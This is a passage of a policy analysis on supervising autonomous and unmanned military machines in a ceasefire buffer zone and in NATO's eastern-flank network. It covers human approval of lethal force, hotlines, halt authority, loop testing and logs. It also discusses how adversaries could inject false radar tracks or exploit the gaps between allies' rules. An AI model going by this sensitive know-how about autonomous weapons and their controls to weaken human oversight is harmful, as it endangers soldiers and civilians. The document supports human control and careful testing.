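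The safety argument became stronger on 21 September 2026, when mines injured three South Korean soldiers in the zone. The army's chief of staff, Kim Kyu-ha, then told the American commander in Korea that robots and drones should go in instead of people, as The Korea Times' *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (2026) reported. Kim also acknowledged that the technology had gaps and that a machine could accidentally cross the line and set off an incident. He said the changes would take time, and that the army, the defence ministry, the joint chiefs and the UN Command were studying how to use the machines safely.

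Ahn and Kim now both promise gradual change, which answers part of Bosack's criticism that political pressure to show the systems in use was outpacing training and field tests. The timetable is still fairly fast. UA.News' *South Korea plans to create border guard brigades*, which relays a Korea Herald report, gives 2028 for the modernised surveillance system and 2033 for an AI-based system to manage border operations.

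The officials do not resolve the legal dilemma, because none of the four bodies studying the machines is North Korean. The UN Command can judge whether a robot complies with the armistice, but it cannot make the North accept that judgement. North Korea has declared relations with the South hostile, so a new agreement is unlikely soon. The South can still tell the North through the UN Command which machines it is using and where, even if the North never replies. This would not convince the North that the machines are lawful, but it would let North Korean officers identify them.

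According to UA.News, the soldiers caught in the September explosion were clearing a route for a joint inspection, and a joint investigation later concluded that someone had deliberately placed North Korean mines south of the line. If the mines had destroyed a robot instead, three people would have escaped injury, but the two commands might not have investigated as thoroughly.

### How an adversary reads a machine

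Suppose soldiers in the northern army shoot down a drone from the buffer zone. Nobody is hurt, and the duty officer has to decide whether this is an attack on the force or damage to its property.

Governments have sometimes responded with restraint to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of a drone.

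The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this reaction in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He had groups of national security professionals play through crises in which the other side shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. The groups that lost a drone responded with more restraint. The comparison is useful because the two versions of the game were otherwise alike, and a survey experiment supported the result. But the players faced no grieving families or angry voters, and the game did not test how often people would send a drone into danger.

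Commanders seem willing to take more risks with machines. In Defense News' *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around ‘autonomous zone’* (2026), Brigadier General Chris Gent, a NATO land forces officer, described the attraction as "machines taking the risk and absorbing that risk for you". He was talking about defence against an invasion. On a ceasefire line, the same reasoning can lead to more clashes, even if each is less dangerous, as this calculation with invented numbers shows.

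| | Foot patrols | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Trips near the line in a year | 12 | 365 |
| Share that the other army fires on | 5% | 10% |
| Shootings in a year | 0.6 | 36.5 |
| Share of shootings that lead to return fire | 50% | 5% |
| Exchanges of fire in a year | 0.3 | 1.8 |

Shooting at a drone is a tenth as likely to lead to return fire as shooting at a crewed aircraft, but there are six times as many exchanges of fire in a year. A wargame that begins with the shooting cannot measure this increase. The force can limit it by counting flights near either army and requiring the duty officer to approve each one as if a crew were on board.

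Machine errors are also difficult to explain to an adversary, as even human errors can be. On 6 January 2026, ten days after Thailand and Cambodia had agreed a ceasefire, an explosion injured a Thai soldier, and Cambodia reported that one of its weapons had gone off through negligence. Bosack cites this as an accident that threatened the whole agreement. A government can at least name the soldier responsible for a negligent shot and punish him in public. But the evidence that a machine malfunctioned is usually in log files held by the side under suspicion.

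*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study from the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame about a crisis in East Asia in which both sides had autonomous systems. The machines' speed made such misunderstandings worse and led to unintended escalation. Players also changed their machines' level of autonomy to signal resolve. This was a single exploratory game, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

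In the buffer zone, the loss of an unmanned machine should never by itself justify return fire. The duty officer should report the loss, protest and ask for the wreck, and headquarters should decide on any further response. The force should tell both armies about the protest and the demand for the wreck, but it should not promise to do nothing more, because such a promise could encourage soldiers to use the drones for target practice.

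### Notice, predictable patrols and a hotline

The parties can agree to share limits on the machines like those the force already sets for itself. These provisions would suit the buffer zone.

| Subject | What the two armies and the force agree |
|---|---|
| Types | The force uses only listed machines, with a common colour and a flashing light |
| Functions | The list includes what each machine may do, and the force gives notice before a software update adds a function |
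| Numbers and areas | No more than four vehicles move at once, and no machine enters a 300 m strip without notice |
| Weapons | The armed stations stay at listed places, where a third party may inspect them |
| Stray machines | Soldiers wait three minutes before firing at a listed unarmed machine, unless it endangers someone |
| Losses | Whoever finds a wreck reports it, and both sides examine it together |

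The second row is necessary because software can change what a machine does without changing its appearance. A camera that now only records video may identify individual soldiers after an update.

Giving notice saves time in the loop because the other army learns in advance what it would otherwise have to find out during an incident. Suppose a steering fault sends a ground vehicle towards the northern trenches at 3 metres per second. It crosses the 300 m strip in 100 seconds. The duty officer needs perhaps 45 seconds to notice and confirm the fault and another 45 to reach an officer and an interpreter on the hotline, and the northern army then needs 60 to warn its soldiers. The warning arrives after 150 seconds, 50 seconds after the vehicle reaches the trenches. If the soldiers know that the vehicle is unarmed and have agreed to wait three minutes, the warning reaches them with 30 seconds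 to spare.

An attacker could exploit the waiting rule by disguising an armed machine as a listed one. Soldiers may therefore still fire at any machine that endangers people, and a third party should inspect the listed machines.

Predictable patrols make unusual movements easier to recognise. If the northern army knows that at most two vehicles move at once in each 5 km stretch, it will see that a third is either a fault or a breach, and can call to ask which. But predictability also helps smugglers. The force can reduce this problem by announcing maximum numbers, permitted areas and hours, while keeping the exact timetable and the cameras' blind spots secret. Bosack similarly says that transparency does not require disclosing sensitive technical details.

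A hotline can change what an officer believes about an incident. Suppose the northern officer thinks one crossing in ten is deliberate. He expects a call after 90% of accidents but only 30% of deliberate crossings, when the caller would be lying.

| What he thinks before and after | Chance that the crossing was deliberate |
|---|---|
| Before he knows whether anyone will call | 10% |
| After a call | 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.81) = 4% |
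| After no call | 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.09) = 44% |

Answering a hotline call lowers the adversary's suspicion much less than silence raises it, so a hotline that goes unanswered because the duty officer is busy could be worse than none. Hotline calls need their own staff, or at least priority over the queue of alerts.

The value of a call also depends on whether the caller risks anything by lying. If the officer thinks a deliberate intruder would always call and apologise, a call leaves his estimate at 11%, about where it started. The force can make its calls more convincing by offering something he can check, such as the vehicle's recorded route or a joint inspection of its steering. None of this helps if the other side doesn't answer, as happened in April 2023 when North Korea stopped answering routine calls on its lines to the South.

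### NATO's network on its eastern border

Agreements between allies have a different purpose because allies have to act together. NATO's Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative is the largest current attempt to connect the unmanned forces of many countries. It defends against invasion, so its commanders accept risks that would be reckless for a ceasefire force in the buffer zone. But it has already had problems because allies follow different rules.

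General Christopher Donahue, who then led the US Army in Europe and Africa, presented the plan to defend NATO's eastern flank in July 2025. He wanted a fire control system that any nation could use, and launchers that could work with or without a crew and fire any ally's munitions, according to Defense News' *Army Europe chief unveils NATO eastern flank defense plan* (2025). The plan now covers about 3,500 km of border with Russia and Belarus. Its first phase includes Finland, the three Baltic states, Poland, Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria, according to myportal.gr's *Το ΝΑΤΟ χτίζει αντι-drone τείχος από τη Φινλανδία μέχρι τη Μαύρη Θάλασσα*, a Greek account of a Defense News report. The first working defence against drones is due in 2027, according to that report, Adamowski's *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* (2026).

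The front of this defence would be an "autonomous zone" in which only unmanned systems operate at first. Thousands of acoustic sensors, cameras, drones and ground vehicles would detect an invading force and help to attack it before NATO soldiers came within its reach. Gent told Defense News that the size of the zone would depend on the terrain. NATO documents obtained by the German newspaper Bild describe attack drones and remotely controlled gun turrets as the first line of defence, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *NATO ridică o nouă „Cortină de Fier”, cu inteligență artificială*.

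A shared data network connects the parts. Officers call it a "kill web" because information from any sensor can reach any suitable weapon, whereas in the older "kill chain" it passed up to one decision-maker and back down. UA.News' *NATO develops data network for striking targets on eastern flank*, citing Breaking Defense, reports that Major General Christopher Norrie, the acting American army commander in Europe, said each country keeps ownership and control of the data it provides. He also said that artificial intelligence could help generate thousands of options for engaging targets. People would then choose from a list written by software, and would face the difficulties of reviewing it.

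The initiative also sends Russia some signals that are not defensive. When Donahue presented it, he said that NATO could now "take down" Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, from the ground and faster than ever before. Brigadier General Jamie Murray, deputy commander of the Estonian Division, told Defense News that the zone in which NATO attacks an invader could conceivably be on the Russian side of the border. He was describing what would happen if deterrence failed, but a Russian planner who has to assume the worst may see a network that could support an attack.

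The timing of activation could also cause a misunderstanding. Brigadier General Thomas Lowin of NATO's land command said in a German interview that the equipment would become active only under an imminent threat, partly to spare civilians disruption, according to a Czech account, Aktuálně.cz's *NATO chystá revoluční změny. Před ruskou agresí se chce bránit nevídanou cestou*. This keeps the border calmer in peacetime, but NATO would then switch on a long line of weapons in the middle of a crisis, when Russia might take this as preparation for a first strike. NATO could reduce this risk by keeping the sensors on permanently, activating the weapons in announced stages and explaining what each stage means.

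### What officials promise about lethal force

NATO officers have repeatedly said that people will decide on lethal force. Lowin said such decisions would always be up to a person, according to the Slovak news agency SITA. Major Ben Schiff, who manages the data network for the US Army, was less absolute in TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*. He said humans would decide what a drone does but would not need to fly it, because "we don't have a million pilots". He would automate the dull parts of a flight, such as circling in search of targets.

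Gent's account in Defense News is harder to reconcile with these promises. He expects sensors to "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries" (an effector is anything that acts on a target, such as a gun, missile or jammer). He says one remaining hurdle is that NATO nations give autonomous sensors different levels of permission to fire effectors. Such permission would be unnecessary if a person always decided whether to fire.

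Both accounts may be true if the officers are talking about different weapons. A jammer is not lethal, and an interceptor that destroys a drone kills nobody unless the wreckage hits someone. Lowin's promise may therefore cover attacks on soldiers but not the defence against drones, which NATO plans to have working first. "Trigger" may also mean only alerting a weapon's crew. A concept of operations has to replace the word with a definite rule, such as "the radar may aim the gun, but only a person may fire it".

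Gent's example of a disagreement was a drone that enters allied airspace in peacetime. Governments have to decide whether to shoot it down, considering where it might land. One may fire over a forest while another may not fire at all, and both can have good reasons.

*The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (2026), by Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, gives a more formal example. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control, while American policy permits them subject to appropriate levels of human judgement. The German evidence is dated, because that coalition lost office in 2025. It is also limited, because a coalition agreement is not a military order. Gent's remark is better evidence that the problem exists, since he is responsible for making the systems work together and has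 no reason to invent an obstacle.

NATO has common principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence, including lawfulness, accountability and traceability. Oktenli points out that these principles do not specify which rule prevails when the machines of two allies with different rules act together.

### One state's radar and another's weapon

Suppose two allies, A and B, share the buffer zone. A runs the radars and cameras in the western half, and B runs the eastern half, where the command centre stands. B operates the one weapon that headquarters has approved to protect the people there, an interceptor that can destroy incoming drones. B's rules let the interceptor fire unless a person vetoes the shot. A's rules require a person to approve every shot, including shots that rely on A's data.

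A's radar picks up a drone 6 km away, flying towards the command centre at 20 metres per second. The interceptor needs 60 seconds to reach it and has to hit it at least 1 km out, so that the wreck does not fall on a village. The drone will be 1 km away in 250 seconds, so someone has to decide within 190 seconds. Sensing and the network take 12 of those, which leaves 178 seconds for people.

| Rule | Time people need | Detection range required |
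|---|---|---|
| B fires unless a person vetoes the shot | None | 2.4 km |
| B's officer approves | 30 seconds | 3 km |
| A's officer confirms the track, then B's officer approves | 80 seconds | 4 km |

If the drone is detected at 6 km, even the slowest rule leaves 98 seconds to spare, so the two allies can follow A's rule without weakening the defence. If a hill hides the drone until it is 2.5 km away, people have only 3 seconds, and both kinds of approval come too late. A's approval requires about 1 km more detection range, because the drone covers that distance in the extra 50 seconds. The allies may therefore be able to settle their disagreement by putting a radar on the hill.

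An alert sent across the border to an ally raises the same problems of evidence as any other alert. B's officer may see only a symbol marked "hostile drone", while A's operators may know that farmers in the western half spray their crops with drones of the same size. The network should therefore pass on everything that an alert within one force has to show. An error can also spread further on a shared network. A false track that an enemy inserts into A's radar would reach every weapon that relies on that radar. The Atlantic Council, an American research institute, warns that interference with data could affect NATO's ability to see, decide and act once its operations depend on AI.

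If the interceptor destroys a medical drone, the two governments will have to establish who is responsible. Oktenli names three candidates: the state whose weapon fired, the state whose sensors supplied the target, and the commander who set the network's threshold. General international law already covers part of this. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state that knowingly assists another's unlawful act is responsible for that assistance. But A can hardly know how its data will be used if the network passes it on automatically within two seconds.

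The allies can divide responsibility before they connect their systems. Ally B should answer for the decision to fire, because its officer could have stopped the shot. Ally A should answer for the accuracy of its data and for reporting faults it knows about. The commander who configures the network should answer for which data can reach which weapon. This division will not prevent every dispute, but it gives each person something definite to check beforehand.

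### Whether the strictest rule should apply

As a general solution, Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold for using force in machine-readable form. A shared system would apply the strictest declared threshold and log which one it used, and the allies would rehearse their disagreements in exercises. His earlier article in Global Security Review, *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), also called for a common procedure that could halt any ally's machine.

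The rule protects cautious governments from unknowingly taking part in a strike their own rules forbid. Oktenli thinks a coalition commander cannot always prevent this, because the machines may act before the commander has time to decide. The rule also suits a ceasefire line, where firing wrongly is usually worse than failing to fire.

One objection is that a single state could stop the defence from acting by declaring a threshold that the force cannot meet in time. Suppose that each state has a 10% chance of doing this in a given attack, and that the states decide independently.

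| States whose thresholds count | Chance that at least one blocks the shot |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 8, as in the first phase of NATO's initiative | 57% |
| 32, the whole alliance | 97% |

These percentages are only illustrative, since real allies influence each other, but they show that the number of states matters a great deal. A sensible version of the rule would count only the states involved in the particular shot: the owners of the weapon and the sensor, and the state on whose territory the wreck or missile may fall. Sharing a computer network would not by itself give a government 2,000 km away a say.

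A strict state could also withdraw its own contribution without forbidding the shot. In the buffer zone, A could withhold its radar data, and B could still fire if its own radar had found the drone. This is possible in principle if, as Norrie says, each country controls its own data. But the warning would be shorter, and an ally might die whom A's data would have saved. A government should decide before a crisis whether it accepts those consequences.

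The thresholds can also differ by target and situation. A state might require human approval for any shot that could kill a person, but only the chance to veto an interceptor fired at a drone over empty fields. It might declare one set of rules for peacetime and another for an invasion, and decide in advance who may switch between them. In *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (2025), Air Vice-Marshal Mike Hart, a retired British officer, argues for delegating authority in advance because he expects a major war to overwhelm NATO's present targeting process. Governments can delegate in advance and still apply the strictest rule, as long as each one chooses what it delegates.

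Hart wants a system that can handle hundreds of strikes a day. At the pace assumed earlier for Ukraine's target reviews, about five analysts could review 300 a day, so the volume alone does not rule out human approval. Approval becomes difficult when strikes come in bursts, or when a target such as a missile leaves only seconds to decide. The wartime rules should therefore delegate those cases to the system and keep human approval for the rest.

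Oktenli's rule does not always identify one state's restrictions as the strictest, because restrictions can differ in kind. Suppose state A requires a person's approval but allows shots anywhere, while state B allows automatic fire but only at least 5 km from a village. The system would have to apply both conditions, and the combined rule is stricter than either state's own. With eight states, the combination might rule out nearly everything, even though no government had intended that. The allies would have to work out the combined rule before deployment and check what it still permits.

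The log is the easiest part of the proposal to support. It should record whose data the system used, which version of each state's rules applied, who approved or refused, and when. But it would also identify the state whose rule prevented a shot. If people died as a result, that state would come under heavy pressure to relax its threshold. Governments may prefer vague rules for this reason.

In his earlier article, Oktenli also suggests that allies could publish their thresholds, but he warns that adversaries will study how the allies' machines respond and provoke the alliance where its members' rules differ. Publishing the details would make those differences easier to find. The allies should share the full rules among themselves and tell the adversary only what helps it avoid an accident, such as which areas to stay out of and how to reach the duty officer.

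In the buffer zone, the strictest rule should apply to every shared use of force, except that each state may use its own sensors and weapons to defend its people from an attack already under way, within the limits headquarters has set. The northern army will not know which ally fired, or under whose rules, and will probably hold the whole force responsible. The two allies therefore also need to agree on a single officer who will answer the hotline and can halt both their forces.

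## How the design is tested and revised

The two allies may agree that one officer can halt both their forces. Even if the radios and vehicles have each passed their own tests, the allies won't know whether this works until that officer has tried it on a busy night, with machines moving in both halves of the zone.

### Why working parts can make a failing loop

Suppose the duty officer recalls a ground vehicle at night and an angry crowd gathers on its route home. The limit for groups of more than five people requires the vehicle to stop and refer the decision, and its request waits in the queue of alerts. The duty officer has seen the vehicle acknowledge the recall and believes it is on its way back, but it is stopped in the crowd. The recall, the limit and the link have all worked as designed, so a test of the vehicle alone would find nothing wrong.

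Small losses at each step also add up. For example, the classifier flags 95% of armed men walking towards one army's line, and the time budget showed that about 75% of warnings come in time when the centre receives 30 alerts an hour. If 99% of alerts get through, reviewers judge 90% correctly and the loudspeaker works 99% of the time, the share of these men who receive a correct warning in time is 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.99, or 63%. The largest loss comes from timing, which isn't a property of any single piece of equipment.

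That calculation treats the steps as independent, but fog makes both the classifier and the queue worse at the same time.

### From the tabletop to the whole zone

The force can test the concept in stages that become more realistic and more expensive.

| Stage | Question | Result that stops progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Does everyone agree who decides what? | Two people claim the same decision, or nobody does |
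| Simulation with the real reviewers and duty officers | Can they judge alerts well and in time on a busy night? | Too many answers come late, or reviewers miss too many planted errors |
| Field trial outside the zone | Do sensors, links and machines behave in real terrain as they did in simulation? | A machine crosses a firm limit or departs from its lost-link procedure |
| Limited deployment on one 5 km stretch, with the armed stations locked | How do villagers and both armies react? | Soldiers fire at a machine, or nobody can explain a near miss |
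| Expansion, one stretch at a time | Does the loop still work as the load grows? | A measure falls below the level set for the simulation |

Before each stage begins, headquarters should write down, with numbers, the results that would require a stop. Otherwise, a commander with a deployment date to meet will find it easy to explain away a bad result.

The limited deployment can make alert review look faster than it will be at full scale. One stretch out of eight produces about four alerts an hour, and with three reviewers on duty almost none of those alerts would wait, but the whole zone would produce 30 an hour. The centre can add about 26 recorded alerts an hour to the live ones so that reviewers work under the load they will eventually face.

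### Measuring the whole loop

Five measures cover most of what can go wrong between the parts.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions in time | Interventions that took effect before the deadline, divided by all the cases that called for one | Testers leave out cases that nobody noticed |
| Seeded errors caught | Wrong labels that reviewers corrected, divided by all the wrong labels testers planted | Testers plant only obvious errors |
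| Referral delay | Time from a reviewer's question to a usable answer | An average hides the slowest answers |
| Behaviour after link loss | Deliberate cuts after which the machine followed its procedure, divided by all the cuts | Testers cut the radio but leave satellite positioning on |
| Near misses | Events in which luck or the last safeguard prevented harm, per 1,000 alerts | A rise may only mean that people report more |

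Suppose 40 cases in a trial call for an intervention. Thirty interventions arrive in time, six arrive late, and in four cases nobody notices the problem. The correct score is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and dividing by the 36 attempts gives a figure that is too high, 83%. The organisers of a trial know about the four unnoticed cases because they staged them, but in real operations somebody has to search the recordings for such cases.

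Seeded errors test reviewers for automation bias, so they should include both rifles labelled as hoes and hoes labelled as rifles. If reviewers catch 180 of 200 seeded errors, their true detection rate is probably between 85% and 94%.

An average alone doesn't adequately describe referral delays. If nine answers take one minute each and another takes 30, the average is 3.9 minutes, although no answer took about that long. The walker's time budget allowed 90 seconds for a referral, so it is more useful to report that nine answers met the limit and one did not.

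When testers cut the link to a drone, they should also ask the duty officer to mark on a map where he thinks it is. The drone may follow its lost-link procedure perfectly while the officer, mistaken about its location, keeps other machines away from the wrong field.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a field trial sends people past the sensors 300 times and the loop handles every case correctly. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When no trial fails, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

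At 109 alerts a day, a 1% failure rate would mean about one failure a day. The clean record does not rule out that rate, and it is even weaker evidence against lower ones.

| True failure rate | Chance of 300 clean trials | Clean trials needed to put the upper bound there | Time needed at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 300 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 3,000 | 10 months |
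| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 30,000 | 8 years |

Even the last row might not be good enough. If one alert in 10,000 led to a wrongful shot, the force would fire one about every three months.

Real trials are also less independent than the formula assumes. If the force runs its 300 trials over ten nights, and the likely faults (fog, a tired shift, a bad software setting) affect a whole night at a time, it has effectively run only ten independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 26% of nights. If testers repair the system after a failure, they should not simply add the clean trials from before the repair to the new count, because those trials were of a different system.

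Simulation can add many thousands of trials, but only of failures that somebody thought to include. Separate safeguards help more. If a wrongful shot can happen only when the reviewer, the duty officer and the station's lock all fail, and each fails independently in fewer than one case in 100, all three fail together less than once in a million cases. But the same misleading picture may deceive both the reviewer and the officer. If the officer repeats one in ten of the reviewer's errors, and the lock does not stop a shot the officer has ordered, the rate rises to one in 1,000. Field trials alone cannot rule out a rare catastrophe, so the force has to depend on limits and locks that still work when people make mistakes.

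### What American and British policy requires

The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, including faults that appear only when parts interact. The military departments must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgement, and must periodically review whether operators and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy.

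For weapons that need senior approval, the directive comes close to requiring a loop test. Before deployment, officials must verify that the equipment, screens, doctrine and training have together been shown to let people exercise that judgement. No machine in the buffer zone needs this review, so the commander there would have to order an equivalent test himself. The directive doesn't set a number of trials or an acceptable failure rate, but it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds.

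These duties come from the 2023 text, and the revision ordered in June 2026 may change them. Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that assurance, one of the same presidential memorandum's four pillars, requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

Britain's equivalent, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, is broader. It applies to surveillance and command software as well as weapons, so it would cover the zone's cameras. Testers must try the AI in all the conditions it is designed for, including boundary conditions and realistic unusual cases, and show that it behaves safely outside those conditions. Users must take part in testing, including tests of software updates. Under the policy, it is also essential to train people on cases that strain the human-machine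 team and force it back to older methods. In the buffer zone, this training could include a night with the classifier switched off.

JSP 936 does not set a failure rate either, but calls for confidence in proportion to the risk. *Principles into Practice*, a British guide to applying such policy, adds that combat may require much higher reliability than training does. The law firm Burges Salmon concludes from a 2026 handbook by Britain's Defence AI Centre that suppliers need evidence about whole systems as well as performance figures for a model.

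It is uncertain how much of this happens in practice. The cover note to JSP 936 describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that a 2026 review by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive, including what counts as adequate evidence.

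### The trials in Lithuania, Finland and Latvia

NATO has been testing parts of a supervised unmanned force to defend its eastern border. German forces used unmanned ground vehicles and counter-drone equipment in operations in Lithuania in September 2025, and a trial in Finland that December focused on connectivity. Brigadier General Gent described both to Defense News, but the article contains no results from either, so it doesn't show how often the links failed or whether people intervened in time.

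Crystal Arrow, an exercise in Latvia in May 2026, involved around 2,500 soldiers and 500 pieces of equipment, according to Shephard's *NATO boosts uncrewed usage and shifts on concept of operations* (2026). The organisers gave wheeled robots to the force playing the enemy, while the defenders had only aerial drones. Military Times' *Near Russian border, NATO grapples with ground robots in combat* (2026) reports that the robots scouted up to 15 km away, including when it was too windy for drones to fly, and destroyed a defended road obstacle.

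The main technical problem was that the dense, boggy forest interfered with the satellite internet link people used to control the robots, so the commander had to plan his advance around the tree cover. This had been less of a concern in the more open country of Ukraine. Orchards could also interfere with the signal, so a buffer zone that contains them needs its own field trial, even if its vehicles have worked well elsewhere.

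Soldiers spent only two or three days learning to use the robots, and a trainer from one manufacturer said his company usually spends longer on training in Ukraine. The Latvian commander found the robots fairly simple to operate, which is encouraging, but supervising them through a failure takes a different skill from driving them.

Military Times gives no figures on how often or how long the links failed, what the robots did in the meantime, or how many orders arrived too late. The reporter wrote during the exercise, before the two sides had compared their accounts, and NATO had paid for the journalists' travel. A NATO officer in charge of lessons learned said he mainly wanted to hear whether the robots gave a tactical advantage. The robots could give one even if they were poorly supervised. Crystal Arrow involved 2,500 soldiers, but it was only one test of the concept, against defenders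 who had never faced such robots.

Counter-drone tests in Latvia had mixed results. An officer quoted in *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses* (Ruitenberg, 2026) thought drones were "a couple of steps ahead" of the defences against them.

NATO came closer to testing a whole loop in October 2026, when its FUSE event in Latvia linked experiments on networks, targeting and counter-drone defence. *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) reports that a general described them as "one operational chain". Cazalet also photographed a mock Shahed attack drone, used as a target, that was still gliding after an interceptor had struck it.

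The two allies set their 1 km limit to keep the wreck off a village, but a drone that is hit at a height of 300 m and glides five metres forward for every metre it falls travels 1.5 km. A test of the interceptor might count that hit as a success, but in the buffer zone it would expose a mistake in the design. Moving the limit out by 500 m would use up 25 of the 98 seconds left under the slowest approval rule.

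### Reconstructing who decided what

Suppose a ground vehicle drives into the northern strip and soldiers fire at it. To find out why, investigators need the sensor data, the versions of the software and limits in force, and every message as both sender and receiver recorded it. They also need to know who was on duty and what authority each person held. For each decision, the log should show what was on the reviewer's screen, because a warning that was in the database but hidden behind another window could not have influenced him.

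Logs can mislead investigators if their clocks disagree. Suppose the command centre's log shows that the reviewer vetoed a trip at 02:14:20, and the vehicle's log shows that it set off at 02:14:05. The veto seems to have come 15 seconds too late. But if the vehicle's clock was 30 seconds slow, the vehicle really set off at 02:14:35, 15 seconds after the veto. Investigators would have blamed the reviewer for being slow when the vehicle had set off despite the veto. Every log's clock therefore needs regular checks against a common clock.

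Each machine should keep its own log in case the link fails, and the centre should keep a copy that its staff cannot alter. A third party could hold a digital fingerprint of each night's logs, a short code that changes if anyone edits them. The force could then show the northern army that a record is unaltered without handing over all its data in advance.

Reviews should cover near misses as well as shootings. If a vehicle stops 20 m short of a trench only because its battery runs out, the fault is as serious as if the vehicle had kept going. People will report such events only if they expect reviewers to look for causes before looking for someone to punish.

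### Who may suspend the force

Stopping the machines should take less authority than restarting them. Any reviewer should be able to hold one machine, and the duty officer should be able to halt everything that moves and lock all the armed stations. The fixed cameras keep recording during a halt, so the zone is still watched. Ending that watch remains a decision for headquarters.

Some events should trigger a suspension without debate, such as a machine crossing a firm limit, a station unlocking without an order, or a veto having no effect. JSP 936 similarly requires users to stop using a system if it behaves outside acceptable bounds in operation, and to keep it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

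Headquarters should decide when to restart the system, after someone outside the local centre has examined the cause. UK Defence Journal reports that each major organisation in the British ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, but that officer may still be close to the people running the system. JSP 936 recommends that large projects also have an independent ethics check. A restart after a serious incident should be reviewed just as independently.

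### When the design needs approval again

The American directive requires a new senior review if an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that the original approval no longer covers it. Smaller software changes still need tests to confirm that critical safety features work as before. Under JSP 936, using a system in a new context means re-examining how people control it. When an AI learns from new data, testers must check its old behaviour as well as the new, because it may have lost an ability.

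For the buffer zone, the list has to include changes to people and rules.

| Change | Example | What the force repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The classifier learns from winter pictures | Old and new test cases, then the simulation with reviewers |
| Mission | Vehicles begin to carry injured people | Every stage, from the tabletop onwards |
| Surroundings | A village expands towards a patrol route | The tabletop and a field trial on that route |
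| Opponents' methods | Smugglers start using jammers | The field trial, with jamming |
| People or rules | The night shift falls from three reviewers to two | The simulation at the busiest hour |

No software test would reveal the problem in the last row. Two reviewers who take 4 minutes per alert can finish at most 30 an hour, so if an average of 30 arrive at random times each hour, the queue tends to keep growing.

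Changes can also happen without anyone making a decision. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use as its surroundings or its adversaries change. Some algorithms keep learning after deployment, which *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) describes as internal drift. In a sensitive environment, the force should turn off this learning and install updates at fixed times, so that everyone knows which version headquarters has approved.

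Frequent updates leave little time for testing. The maker of one robot used in Crystal Arrow updates it about every three months. At ten trials a day, 300 trials take a third of that period, and the 30,000 needed for a bound of one in 10,000 would span more than 30 versions. The American directive also calls for weapons that people can reprogram quickly to correct a fault, and slow testing would delay those corrections.

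Testers can save time by replaying a library of recorded incidents overnight after each update, so that reviewers can concentrate on cases in which the results changed. After an incident, the duty officer may also need to tighten a limit immediately, without waiting for approval, but loosening a limit should always require approval from headquarters. Someone should still check how a tighter limit affects the queue of decisions referred to people, since a rule that makes machines refer more decisions can overload the people answering them.
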